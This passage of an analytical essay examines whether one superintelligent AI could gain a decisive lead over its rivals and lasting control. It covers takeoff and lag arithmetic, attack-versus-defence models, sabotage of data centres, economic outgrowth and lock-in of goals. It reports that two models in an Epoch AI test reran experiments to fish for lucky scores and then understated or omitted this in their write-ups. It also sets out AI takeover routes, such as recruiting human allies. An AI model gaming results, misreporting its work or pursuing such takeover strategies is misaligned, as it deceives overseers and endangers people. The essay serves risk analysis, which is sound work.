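The comparison also leaves out the most important difference between the two cases, which is that gorillas did not design, train or own humans. AI developers can test their systems for dangerous tendencies, decide which ones to copy and control their power supply, and courts will recognise them as the owners of the machines. People can also use some AI systems to watch others, whereas gorillas had no humans working for them. None of this guarantees that people would stay in control of something far more intelligent, but what happened to gorillas is poor evidence that people would lose it.

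A system far more intelligent than any person would still need a way to act on the world. If it had money, a network connection and people or robots to work for it, it probably could gain a great deal of power. People could give it these advantages. Companies already connect their AI agents to the internet, because customers have little use for an agent that can't reach anything.

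## Would one system get far enough ahead of the others?

Suppose five rival systems all had money, network access and people working for them. Each could gain a great deal of power, but none would necessarily be able to overrule the other four. The collective claim could still be true in that case, but the single-agent claim requires one system to get far ahead. The leading AI developers are currently close together, so defenders of the single-agent claim have to explain why the gap would widen.

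### Takeoff length and lag

Bostrom explains this in the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence* by comparing how long the takeoff lasts with the *lag*, the time by which the second-best project trails the first. If the takeoff lasts a week and the lag is six months, the leader finishes before anyone else has begun. If the takeoff lasts thirty years, a six-month lag hardly matters, because several projects will go through the takeoff at the same time and none will get far ahead. If the takeoff lasts months or a few years, either outcome is possible.

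Bostrom looked at how far the runner-up typically lagged behind the leader in earlier technology races. *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), a summary of his chapter for an online reading group, puts the lag at a few months to a few years. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb about four years after the United States did, and the first American satellite reached orbit about four months after Sputnik. If the lags in AI are similar, a takeoff of a few days would almost certainly have a single frontrunner.

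The lag between the leader and its followers may also change. It shrinks if ideas spread to followers, or if a government regulates the leader or seizes its gains. It grows if a project that is far enough ahead can easily stay there, or if copies of one AI system replace human researchers, who might leak secrets or change sides. Bostrom expects a takeoff to speed up, so a project that starts only slightly late might still be in the slow early stretch when the leader reaches superintelligence.

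A system would have to gain most of its lead late, after the point Bostrom calls "crossover", when it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. Before crossover, most of its improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests, as Grace remarks, that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. One would therefore expect a close race today whether or not Bostrom is right about what comes later.

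### How a short lag can become a large gap

If a system's ability doubles every D months and its closest rival trails by L months, the leader is ahead by a factor of

gap = 2^(L/D).

If ability doubles every six months, a leader three months ahead of its rival is 2^(3/6), or about 1.4, times as capable. If the leader then automates its research and progress becomes ten times faster, ability doubles about every 18 days. That is five doublings in three months, so the leader is 2^5 = 32 times as capable as a rival that is still three months behind.

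The rival will also automate its research once it reaches the level at which the leader did. By then the leader has had its five fast doublings. Both then improve at the same rate, so the gap stays at a factor of 32.

A ceiling on progress would make the gap temporary. If progress stops at 64 times the level at which research became automatic, the leader reaches the ceiling after six doublings, or 3.6 months, and the rival reaches it after 6.6 months. In the three months between, the leader's advantage shrinks from 32-fold to nothing. The leader would have to act quickly, and it might not be able to turn so short a lead into lasting control. The advantage also depends on what is doubling, because running 32 times as many copies of a system helps a lot but doesn't make each copy 32 times as clever.

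Cotra applied this reasoning to the present industry in June 2026. She wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of each other for the previous couple of years, and that ChatGPT and Claude were fairly interchangeable. But once AI greatly speeds up AI research, the same few months would mean a much larger difference in capability. She sees "a good chance" that a company a few months ahead when AI matches human researchers would soon have AI vastly more powerful than its competitors' AI. She thinks the size of that chance depends on the speed of takeoff.

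The rival in the example learns nothing from the leader, which is unrealistic because companies publish papers, lose employees and suffer thefts. One reader of Grace's summary asked why a follower with access to the leader's code couldn't run it as soon as it noticed the leader doing so. Another replied that the follower might take a while to accept that its own technology wasn't going to win, and that the code might be written for different computers. Those sound like delays of weeks, perhaps months, and even weeks would matter in a very fast takeoff. The follower would also need enough chips to run the copied code.

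Developers worry about helping their rivals. When the evaluation group METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it did so to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", as quoted in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A leading developer could go further and keep its best system to itself, a possibility Cotra raises. Rivals could then no longer study the system as customers, but the developer would give up a lot of income.

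### How close are the developers now?

As of November 2026, the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index came from rival companies, Anthropic (Fable 5.2) and OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra), according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). The research group Epoch AI maintains the index, which combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI can also express a gap in scores as a length of time, the measure required for Bostrom's argument, by looking up when the best model first reached a given score.

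Open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is a short time for a technology to spread from the most advanced companies to anyone with enough hardware.

The gap between the United States and China is harder to estimate. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. But Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as quoted by Business Today (2026), states that the gap "has effectively closed", that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, and that Anthropic's best model was only 2.7% ahead in March 2026.

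Part of the disagreement must come from the choice of tests. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks of its own choosing. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, so whether it was ahead depended on which American model it was compared with. A lead of 2.7% is also hard to interpret without knowing how long the follower would take to gain 2.7%. Epoch AI's figure is more useful here, although an average that goes back to 2023 will be slow to show any recent narrowing. The strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, so the four-month figure for open models suggests that China's lag has shortened this year.

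Open models can be fewer months behind closed models without being any closer in capability. In 2026, they trailed by an average of 8 points on the index. Epoch AI puts the frontier's usual pace since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so 8 points would normally take nearly seven months. Open models were only four months behind, which fits if the frontier has lately advanced about 24 points a year. This is a crude calculation from two averages, but it is consistent with the arithmetic above for a period when progress speeds up.

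These comparisons cover only publicly available models. The leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, and nobody outside the companies can say how far apart those are.

### Could better software alone make progress accelerate?

The factor of 32 came from assuming that automated research would be ten times faster. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the most detailed public attempt to work out what would actually happen, examines what would follow if AI systems could do every part of AI research while the supply of chips stayed fixed. Better software would let the same chips run more automated researchers, who would improve the software further. But the easy discoveries come first, and later ones take more work.

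A toy model shows how the two forces compete. One automated researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, so the second takes six and the third takes 18. The doublings then take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. But if each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, a little over 1 month and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into eight months. Physical limits would end this acceleration before then, but nobody knows how soon.

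Forethought describes the balance with a number, r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The doublings get shorter if r is above 1, get longer if it is below 1, and all take the same time if it is exactly 1.

This number also affects how a lead develops. Imagine that the leader's first doubling takes a month, and that a follower automates its research one month after the leader and then goes through the same stages, without copying anything. Forethought's doubling times give roughly these gaps between them:

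| Doublings the leader has completed | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times ahead | 2 times ahead | 2 times ahead |
| 3 | 1.5 times ahead | 2 times ahead | 4 times ahead |
| 5 | 1.2 times ahead | 2 times ahead | 10 times ahead |

When r is 0.7, the follower gradually closes in, even though the leader's software improves about thirtyfold in the first year. When r is 3, the leader completes its five doublings in about 73 days and is pulling away. A lead therefore grows only if progress keeps getting faster, however fast it already is.

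Forethought's best guess is that r is between 1 and 4. This is based partly on work by Epoch AI, whose central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic problem. Forethought adjusts upwards from these figures because they mostly measure efficiency and leave out new capabilities. The evidence favours acceleration on the whole, but the range for image recognition, which Forethought considers the most relevant of these cases, extends below 1.

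A more serious problem is that all these estimates come from years when computing power was also growing. Researchers need chips to test their ideas. If much of the past progress came from the extra chips, a million automated researchers sharing a fixed supply would spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

Suppose we extend the model so that research output depends equally on labour and computing power. Doubling the researchers without adding chips then multiplies output by only √2, and progress accelerates only if r × 0.5 exceeds 1. With r at 1.4, the product is 0.7, so progress slows down instead. But better algorithms can also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If each doubling in software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many useful experiments, computing power has in effect doubled as well, and the condition goes back to r > 1. Forethought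 relies on an argument of this kind, and gives a similar reply to the objection that training each new model takes months. The argument is weaker if ideas that succeed in small models often fail in large ones, because researchers then can't learn what they need from small experiments and have to keep running large ones.

Past data can't easily settle this because the numbers of researchers and chips rose together. Experiments that hold one fixed and vary the other would be more informative.

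### What has AI added to AI research so far?

METR's study of Anthropic is the closest look at the process that anyone outside a company has had. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement.) METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. It saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, though Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis. Some close observers had expected much less; the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

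Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold that its own safety policy calls dramatic acceleration. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation is naive because it assumes that r will stay high enough and that there will be enough chips, both of which are disputed. Even without compounding, doubling the pace of progress would make the same lag a larger gap in ability. In the earlier example, ability would double every three months instead of every six, so a three-month lag would mean a gap of a factor of 2 instead of 1.4.

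But AI can double the speed of a human research team without being able to replace it, and Forethought's feedback loop starts only when AI can do the whole job. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether it can by giving two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asking them to invent a method for the later stages of training a language model (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent human invention, a technique by which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that technique or had internet access.

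GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous reading, but its method slowed training considerably and seems to have been copied from older techniques. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", then mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. An automated laboratory whose researchers did this would base later work on chance results unless somebody checked every result.

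Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, were probably trained on data that included the human method but still failed to match it, so carrying out a known idea was difficult too. Ideas can also spread quickly between rivals. Within months of the technique's publication, models from two competing companies had apparently memorised it.

One task is a small sample, but other tests had similar results. In two case studies in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In the same update, METR found that progress on coding and other checkable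 tasks was still exponential. Developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can mark the answers. It is harder to train a model to choose a promising research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good, and people may disagree even then.

AI already speeds up research that people direct, but as of late 2026 it can't reliably direct research itself. That is a reason to doubt that a self-sustaining intelligence explosion has started. It's a weaker reason to think one is far off, because recent models, as Owen and Bye stress, score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

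### What did the gradualists expect?

Bostrom's critics were arguing that one system was unlikely to pull ahead suddenly before modern language models existed. The economist Robin Hanson debated the question in 2008 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk who thought that one system might improve itself very abruptly. Hanson thought progress came from getting many details right, and that a single insight was unlikely to put one project far ahead. He had spent nine years as an AI researcher, and Grace quotes him as saying he "never saw an architecture choice make a huge difference" compared with other reasonable choices.

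Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made an economic version of the case in a guest contribution to Grace's reading group. A small group with a better technology usually does further research more slowly than everyone else put together. It also earns more by selling the technology than by keeping it to itself, so the technology spreads. Christiano calculated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He found such a jump conceivable but unlikely. A company that spends a hundred times as much would need only a hundredth of the jump, and the biggest developers now spend far more than a billion dollars a year, so this obstacle is lower than in 2014. A later critic, Ben Garfinkel, questioned whether AI would do little of note until one system leapt ahead. He thought that with gradual progress,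 people would have a chance to notice and correct problems in weaker systems.

Much of this has held up. Several companies made AI powerful over a long series of products, and they sold access to almost anyone. Rivals stayed within months of each other, open models followed soon after, and the frontier on Epoch AI's index rose in a fairly straight line for long stretches. People who followed the news could see AI getting better at mathematics along the way.

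Hanson's doubt that a single insight could matter so much has held up less well. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has since risen by 14 points a year, against 6 points a year for models without this technique, so this one innovation seems to have made a huge difference. But it didn't give OpenAI a lasting lead. Google had a reasoning model at the top of the index by March 2025, which supports Hanson's view that a single insight wouldn't leave the other developers far behind.

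The record covers only the period in which people still did most of the research, and Bostrom's argument is mainly about what happens afterwards. Christiano himself allowed for an exception. He wrote that if the ability to do AI research suddenly became the most valuable thing in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. He thought the change would have to be fast and surprise most people. A complete surprise is harder to imagine now that investors and governments read METR's published estimates of the acceleration, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind those estimates.

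## Could a lead be turned into lasting control?

A system that is three months ahead of its rivals has three months to stop them from catching up. If it fails, they reach its level and it can no longer overrule them. The single-agent claim therefore holds only if the leader can use a temporary advantage to disable its rivals, or to outgrow them so far that they can no longer affect the outcome.

### Attack time and defence time

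In a draft called *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this as a race between two power-seeking AI systems. Each goes through a takeoff, which in their usage ends when the system is pursuing its own goals and can plan an attack or a defence. The leader then prepares an attack that would disable the other system permanently. The second system finishes its takeoff later, by the length of the lag, and starts preparing a defence. The leader prevails if

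attack time < lag + defence time.

Suppose the second system finishes its takeoff 15 days after the leader and needs 3 more days to set up its defence. It is then safe from day 18, counting from the end of the leader's takeoff. The leader's attack succeeds if it takes 16 days but comes too late if it takes 30. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call the leader's victory a unipolar outcome and the survival of both systems a multipolar one.

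Nobody knows these times, so the model can also take a probability distribution for each. In one of the draft's examples, all three are normally distributed. The lag averages 15 with a standard deviation of 3, the attack time averages 30 with a standard deviation of 3, and the defence time averages 3 with a standard deviation of 1. If we count in days, the leader's margin (lag plus defence time minus attack time) averages 15 + 3 − 30 = −12 days, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 3² + 1²), or about 4.4 days. The leader wins only if the margin is above zero, which is 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, so its chance of winning is about 0.3%.

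The same formula gives the leader's chances for quicker attacks:

| Average attack time | Chance that the leader prevails |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 0.3% |
| 20 days | 32% |
| 15 days | 75% |
| 10 days | 97% |

The model is useful for finding where people disagree, because two people who agree about the lag can still reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about how long an attack takes. But a few days make too much difference to the result for the model to be useful for forecasting.

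Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think attacking may well be quicker than defending, partly because of research on hacking. If a program has 100 security flaws and the attacker and defender each find one at random, there is only a 1% chance that the defender has fixed the flaw the attacker is about to use. If the defender finds and fixes 99, the attacker's one discovery is useless 99% of the time. So attackers have the advantage when both sides make little effort, and defenders may gain it when both invest heavily. Two superintelligent systems would presumably invest heavily, which makes the evidence from ordinary hacking hard to apply to them.

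### When would the leader choose to attack?

In the simplest version of the model, the leader attacks automatically. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let it weigh its options. If p is its estimate of the chance of victory, it attacks when

p × value of victory + (1 − p) × value of a failed attack > value of not attacking.

Suppose, for illustration, that the leader values victory at 100, leaving the rival alone at 60 and a failed attack at 0. It then attacks only if it is more than 60% sure of winning. If a failed attack would leave it no worse off than not attacking, any chance of victory is worth taking. The leader's restraint therefore depends on how much worse off failure would leave it, for instance if the rival survived and retaliated or refused to trade. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect leaders to attack in nearly all cases where failure would leave them only slightly worse off.

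A system may also not know whether it is ahead, since the leading companies already keep their strongest models to themselves. If it is behind, its attack succeeds only if the lag plus its attack time is shorter than its rival's defence time. With a lag of 15 days, an attack time of 20 days and a defence time of 3 days, that practically never happens. A system that gives itself a 50% chance of being ahead must therefore halve its estimated chance of victory, from 32% to 16%. Preparing an attack also leaves it undefended, which would be fatal if a rival were ahead and attacking.

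Additional rivals also make lasting control harder to achieve. The leader has to beat all of them and divide its resources among more targets, and any of them might attack first. But the closest rival matters most. A rival two years behind is unlikely to be ready before one two weeks behind, so many distant rivals give much less protection than a single close one.

The systems might also make a deal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mostly discount this possibility, drawing on the political scientist James Fearon's explanation of why states fight wars that harm both sides. Each side has reasons to misrepresent its strength, and neither can trust the other to keep a promise. If the leader's advantage is growing, any concession by the weaker side makes a later attack more attractive. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein allow that a leader might keep its word if trade were valuable enough.

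The model favours defenders in one respect, because it assumes that a completed defence works forever. A real defence would need constant updating, and a leader whose advantage kept growing might eventually break a defence that had held at first.

### Why takeoff length still matters

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's basic model implies, contrary to Bostrom's argument, that the length of the takeoff doesn't affect whether the leader can attack before the second system can defend itself. If the takeoff takes T days, the leader can attack after T plus the attack time, and the second system can defend itself after the lag plus T plus the defence time. T cancels when the two totals are compared.

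The algebra is right, but it holds the attack time fixed however fast the takeoff is. With the same lag, a faster takeoff puts the leader further ahead in ability, and a more capable system should be able to attack sooner. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that very advanced systems would both attack and defend more quickly. Suppose a fast takeoff shortens both times by a third, so that the average attack takes 20 days instead of 30 and the average defence takes 2 instead of 3. The leader's chance then rises from 0.3% to about 25%, because the attack is ten days shorter and the defence only one.

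They also concede that the shape of the takeoff could matter if the outcome depends on how strong the two sides are, and not only on who finishes first. In Bostrom's example, a project needs nine months to reach crossover and three more to reach superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would become superintelligent three months before its rival reached crossover. It seems unlikely that finishing its defences on schedule would be enough to keep the rival safe.

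### Would nuclear weapons stop the leader?

The model describes a contest between AI systems, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a conflict with humanity would look more like a conventional war. Some humans also have nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that to give a state a decisive military advantage, superintelligence would have to improve the state's military abilities very abruptly, since other states could keep up with gradual progress or interfere with it. It would also have to stop a nuclear-armed opponent from credibly threatening to retaliate.

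In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang distinguish two levels of military success. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could defeat its opponents in most kinds of conflict but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons until it gained a "strategic monopoly". Only the monopoly would amount to a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. A state might gain such a monopoly by using AI to track hidden submarines and mobile launchers, or to build effective missile defences.

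Those systems would have to be almost perfect. If an opponent could launch 200 warheads in retaliation and the leader had a 99% chance of stopping each one, two would get through on average, and the chance of stopping them all would be 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. A 90% chance of stopping them all would require about a 99.95% chance of stopping each one, in a system that nobody could test under real conditions. Katzke and Futerman point out that the United States might well win an all-out war with China but isn't willing to lose a major city to do so.

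That kind of deterrence depends on what the attacker cares about. A misaligned AI might not care whether cities were destroyed, but it would still need power stations, data centres and chip factories. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be more willing than a group of people to use a decisive advantage. One reader in Grace's online reading group attributed this to different attitudes to risk. A government offered a 50% chance of ruling the world and a 50% chance of destruction would probably decline, but an AI that cared only about the expected size of its gains might accept.

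Nuclear weapons are also most useful against an attack that governments can recognise and attribute to someone, so they would be much less useful against a system that gained influence by advising ministers and running factories.

### Could rivals sabotage the leader first?

A state that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to act before that happens. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival might risk escalation with a limited attack on the leader's data centres rather than accept permanent insecurity. They see few exceptions, such as rivals that are unaware of the danger or believe they can still win the race. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by the think tank IAPS, adds that China would have reason to worry even if it trusted American intentions, because an American artificial superintelligence (ASI) that escaped American control could disempower China as well.

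Hendrycks and colleagues build on this a theory of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. States would spy on each other's AI projects and sabotage any that threatened to produce a monopoly on power. They could begin covertly, with insiders tampering with training data or hackers degrading training runs. If that failed, they could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply or, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centre itself. No state would attempt a monopoly, because each would expect such a response.

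Hendrycks and colleagues consider this the default situation, which needs no treaty, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage and hard to protect. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in.

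A review, *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, doubts that deterrence is the default. Deterrence works only if each state believes that a rival takes superintelligence seriously, would act to stop it, and would either succeed or start a total war. History gives states reason to doubt this. North Korea built nuclear weapons after betting, correctly, that nobody would go far enough to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but China tested a bomb in 1964. Superintelligence would be harder to recognise than a bomb, so a cautious government could always tell itself that it wasn't yet time to act.

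The review also questions whether a state could bomb data centres without starting a wider war, and whether covert sabotage would still work once AI systems did most of the work and checked it for errors. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM would probably be temporary, since hardware and algorithms will keep improving. Under MAIM, states would also want AI systems that strongly favoured their own side and policed its rivals. Training systems this way might make them more likely to seek power for themselves. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives a more hopeful view of stability. Stability requires that each side can see what the other is doing and sabotage it, and states could deliberately improve both abilities.

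Another objection in the review is that sabotage might gain only a few months. But a four-month delay would erase a four-month lead, provided the leader's rivals kept working in the meantime. Repeated sabotage of whichever project was in front could keep several projects close together for a long time.

Speed is the bigger problem. If better software alone can make AI progress accelerate, a takeoff could happen inside an existing data centre, which might look much the same from outside. A rival intelligence agency would have to discover the takeoff, convince its government and carry out the sabotage before it was over. The agency might manage that in a year, but it is very unlikely to do so in a week. The leader could also sabotage its rivals. IAPS describes a scenario in which a country uses a large lead in AI to interfere with its opponents' AI development while building an economic, industrial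 and eventually military advantage.

### Could the leader outgrow everyone else?

An agent that grew rich by selling useful things might never provoke a war. In a comment on his 2014 estimate for a billion-dollar team, Christiano wrote that even a 10,000-fold rise in productivity would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output. A 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces.

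The largest AI companies now start from a much better position. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and operating expenses of $17.5 billion in the three months to the end of September (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). At that rate, it would take in $68 billion and spend $70 billion over a year. World output in 2026 is about $128 trillion.

| | Christiano's team | Anthropic at its late-2026 rate |
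|---|---|---|
| Starting size, per year | $1 billion | $68 billion |
| Growth needed to reach $10 trillion | 10,000-fold | about 150-fold |
| Growth needed to match world output in 2026 | 128,000-fold | about 1,900-fold |

The comparison overstates Anthropic's relative size, because a company's revenue includes what it pays other firms for chips and electricity, while world output counts only the value each firm adds. Still, the obstacle is well under a tenth as large as it was for Christiano's team.

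Anthropic's revenue was also about twelve times what it had been a year earlier. At that rate, 1,900-fold growth would take three years. At the latest quarterly rate of 47%, it would take about five. Neither figure is a forecast, since customers can't buy more than they can pay for. Growth had already slowed from 144% in the previous quarter, and Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Competition passes much of the benefit of AI to the people who buy it, as Christiano expected. To keep that benefit, a company would need a lead large enough to make its rivals' products poor substitutes.

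A leading project might not need most of the world's output to gain control. A reader suggested to Christiano that a project could dominate a small but well-chosen part of the world, such as its armies, or steal what it couldn't earn. Christiano replied that theft works only for someone who is better at it than everyone else. He thought it much more likely that others would seize a dominant firm's assets by force. Anthropic's computers, for example, are in countries with police and armies, so its wealth alone wouldn't give it power over those countries.

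A country is in a different position because it has its own army. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* examines whether the country that leads in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. Two economies that grow at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes. But if growth keeps accelerating, the country that started first pulls away, just as a lead in software grows when each doubling takes less time than the last. Forethought concludes that the leader could come to produce more than 99% of world output, but only if it tried hard to.

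The United States now produces about a quarter of world output. To reach 99%, its economy would have to grow about 290 times as much as the rest of the world's, or roughly eight extra doublings, which would be hard to miss. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries would intervene by force. A comment on the LessWrong version claims that even a small nation could outgrow the rest with a head start of years, or perhaps months, since AI researchers would leak little to its rivals. But the commenter assumes that nobody attacks the country or imposes a very strong embargo. The economic route therefore also requires military power, unless all other countries stay passive while they still have the means to act.

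It also wouldn't establish the single-agent claim on its own, because a country with 99% of world output could still have elections, courts and thousands of competing firms. For the claim to hold, one agent would also have to control that country's AI systems.

### Cortés, Pizarro and the atomic bomb

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country that alone has superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with fewer than 200 men. Readers in Grace's group argued over whether these were real cases of a decisive strategic advantage. One reader thought two such conquests could hardly be a fluke.

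The Spaniards had steel, horses and guns, but Cortés also had tens of thousands of allied soldiers from Tlaxcala and other cities hostile to the Aztecs. Smallpox, which the invaders had brought by accident, killed a large part of the population. Pizarro arrived at the end of an Inca civil war. Other expeditions with similar equipment failed. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men in 1528, and only four reached Mexico. So technology alone doesn't explain the conquests, and the two famous successes make such conquests look more likely than they were.

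The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied in the same discussion that an AI system could have local allies too. Its takeover might look like a war between human factions, one of them taking the AI's advice, that ends with the AI in charge. This seems to me the most useful lesson of the conquests for anyone worried about AI.

Many of Cortés's allies expected to keep their privileges after the war and found out too late that they had helped install a new ruler.

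The American nuclear monopoly lasted from 1945 to 1949 and ended without an attempt at world domination. Some people did propose using it. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, suggested preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The American government instead proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put an international body in control of nuclear technology, but the Soviet Union rejected it.

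The United States may never have had a decisive advantage in this episode. It had few bombs at first, and bombers would have had to carry them through Soviet air defences. A reader in Grace's group pointed out that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and might have responded to an attack by overrunning the rest of Europe. Another reader thought that keeping domination would have been even harder than winning it. We can't tell whether the Americans chose not to seek domination or were unable to achieve it, so the episode is weak evidence about how a leader with a decisive advantage would behave.

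### Could control last?

*Outcomes of the geopolitical singularity* argues that several groups are unlikely to hold a decisive strategic advantage one after another, because the first would use it to entrench itself. No group has yet entrenched itself permanently. Spain ruled Mexico for three hundred years and then lost it, largely to people of Spanish descent who had interests of their own.

AI could remove some of the usual causes of change, such as successors reinterpreting a dictator's wishes. A computer can store an exact copy of an AI system and compare later versions with it. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman have argued that advanced AI would make it technically possible to preserve a set of goals in detail, and to run institutions that pursued them, for millions of years or longer. This would be a *lock-in*, an arrangement that is extremely hard to reverse.

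Keeping several copies of a system's goals can greatly reduce the risk that they are lost to corruption. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a given year, and that once a year the system restores all the copies to match the majority. A single copy would last about a hundred years on average. With five copies, at least three would have to fail in the same year, which would happen about once in 100,000 years. With eleven copies, a majority would fail in the same year about once in two billion years.

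These figures hold only if the copies fail independently. A design flaw shared by all the copies would defeat the scheme, however many there were. Storing the goals exactly also doesn't settle what they mean in new circumstances. A system told to protect "people" might later have to decide whether the word covers digital minds, and its copies might disagree. Each time the system built a more capable successor, it would face its own version of the alignment problem.

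Its rule would also have to survive challenges from outside. With a constant 0.1% chance of being overthrown each year, it would have a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. To last much longer, it would have to keep reducing the risk. One reader in Grace's group doubted that a dominant AI could find every small rival, since one might stay hidden for thousands of years or leave at close to the speed of light. Another answered that it wouldn't have to find them all if it could stop any of them from becoming too powerful, for example by controlling the supply of computing power. That seems feasible on one planet, but it would be harder across several star systems, where a message could take years to arrive and distant copies would have to act on their own judgement.

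Such control would probably be easiest to undo early on. A system that had just disabled its rivals would still depend on people to run power stations, repair data centres and make chips, and those people could refuse. It would stop needing them once it had robots that could do this work and build more robots.

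## Would several superintelligences leave people less dependent?

If no system disables its rivals, several superintelligences could share the world. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think people should prefer this to a single winner. They imagine that each new system has a 10% chance of being aligned. Humanity would then have a 10% chance of a good ruler if one system defeated all the others, whereas about 10% of the systems would be on humanity's side if a large population survived. Even misaligned systems might want human support, much as large countries seek small ones as allies.

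### How many allies would people need?

If each of ten systems has an independent 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. But one aligned system may be unable to protect anyone from the other nine. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that people would need "a critical mass" of aligned systems. The table gives the chance of reaching different thresholds, again assuming independence.

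| Share of systems that must be aligned | One system | Ten systems | A hundred systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5% | 10% | 65% | 98% |
| At least 10% | 10% | 65% | 55% |
| At least 30% | 10% | 7% | almost zero |

With a large population of systems, the result depends much less on chance. If people are safe as long as 5% of the systems are friendly, having a hundred systems makes them almost certainly safe. If 30% must be friendly, people are almost certainly unsafe with a hundred systems and would have better odds with one. The argument for having many systems therefore works only if a friendly minority could hold off a hostile majority, which is more likely if defence is easier than attack.

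People might also matter as coalition partners when the larger powers are evenly matched. Say two AI systems each control 49% of the world's resources, people control the other 2%, and it takes more than half to prevail. Either system can win with human help, so people have as much bargaining power as either of them. If one system had 60%, it could prevail without people. It's also unclear why a superintelligence would negotiate for resources it could simply take.

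### Do rival systems share the same flaws?

If every developer used the same flawed training method, the ten systems might be either all aligned or all misaligned. The chance of having an ally would then stay at 10%, however many systems there were. If full independence and a completely shared flaw are equally likely, the chance is about 38%.

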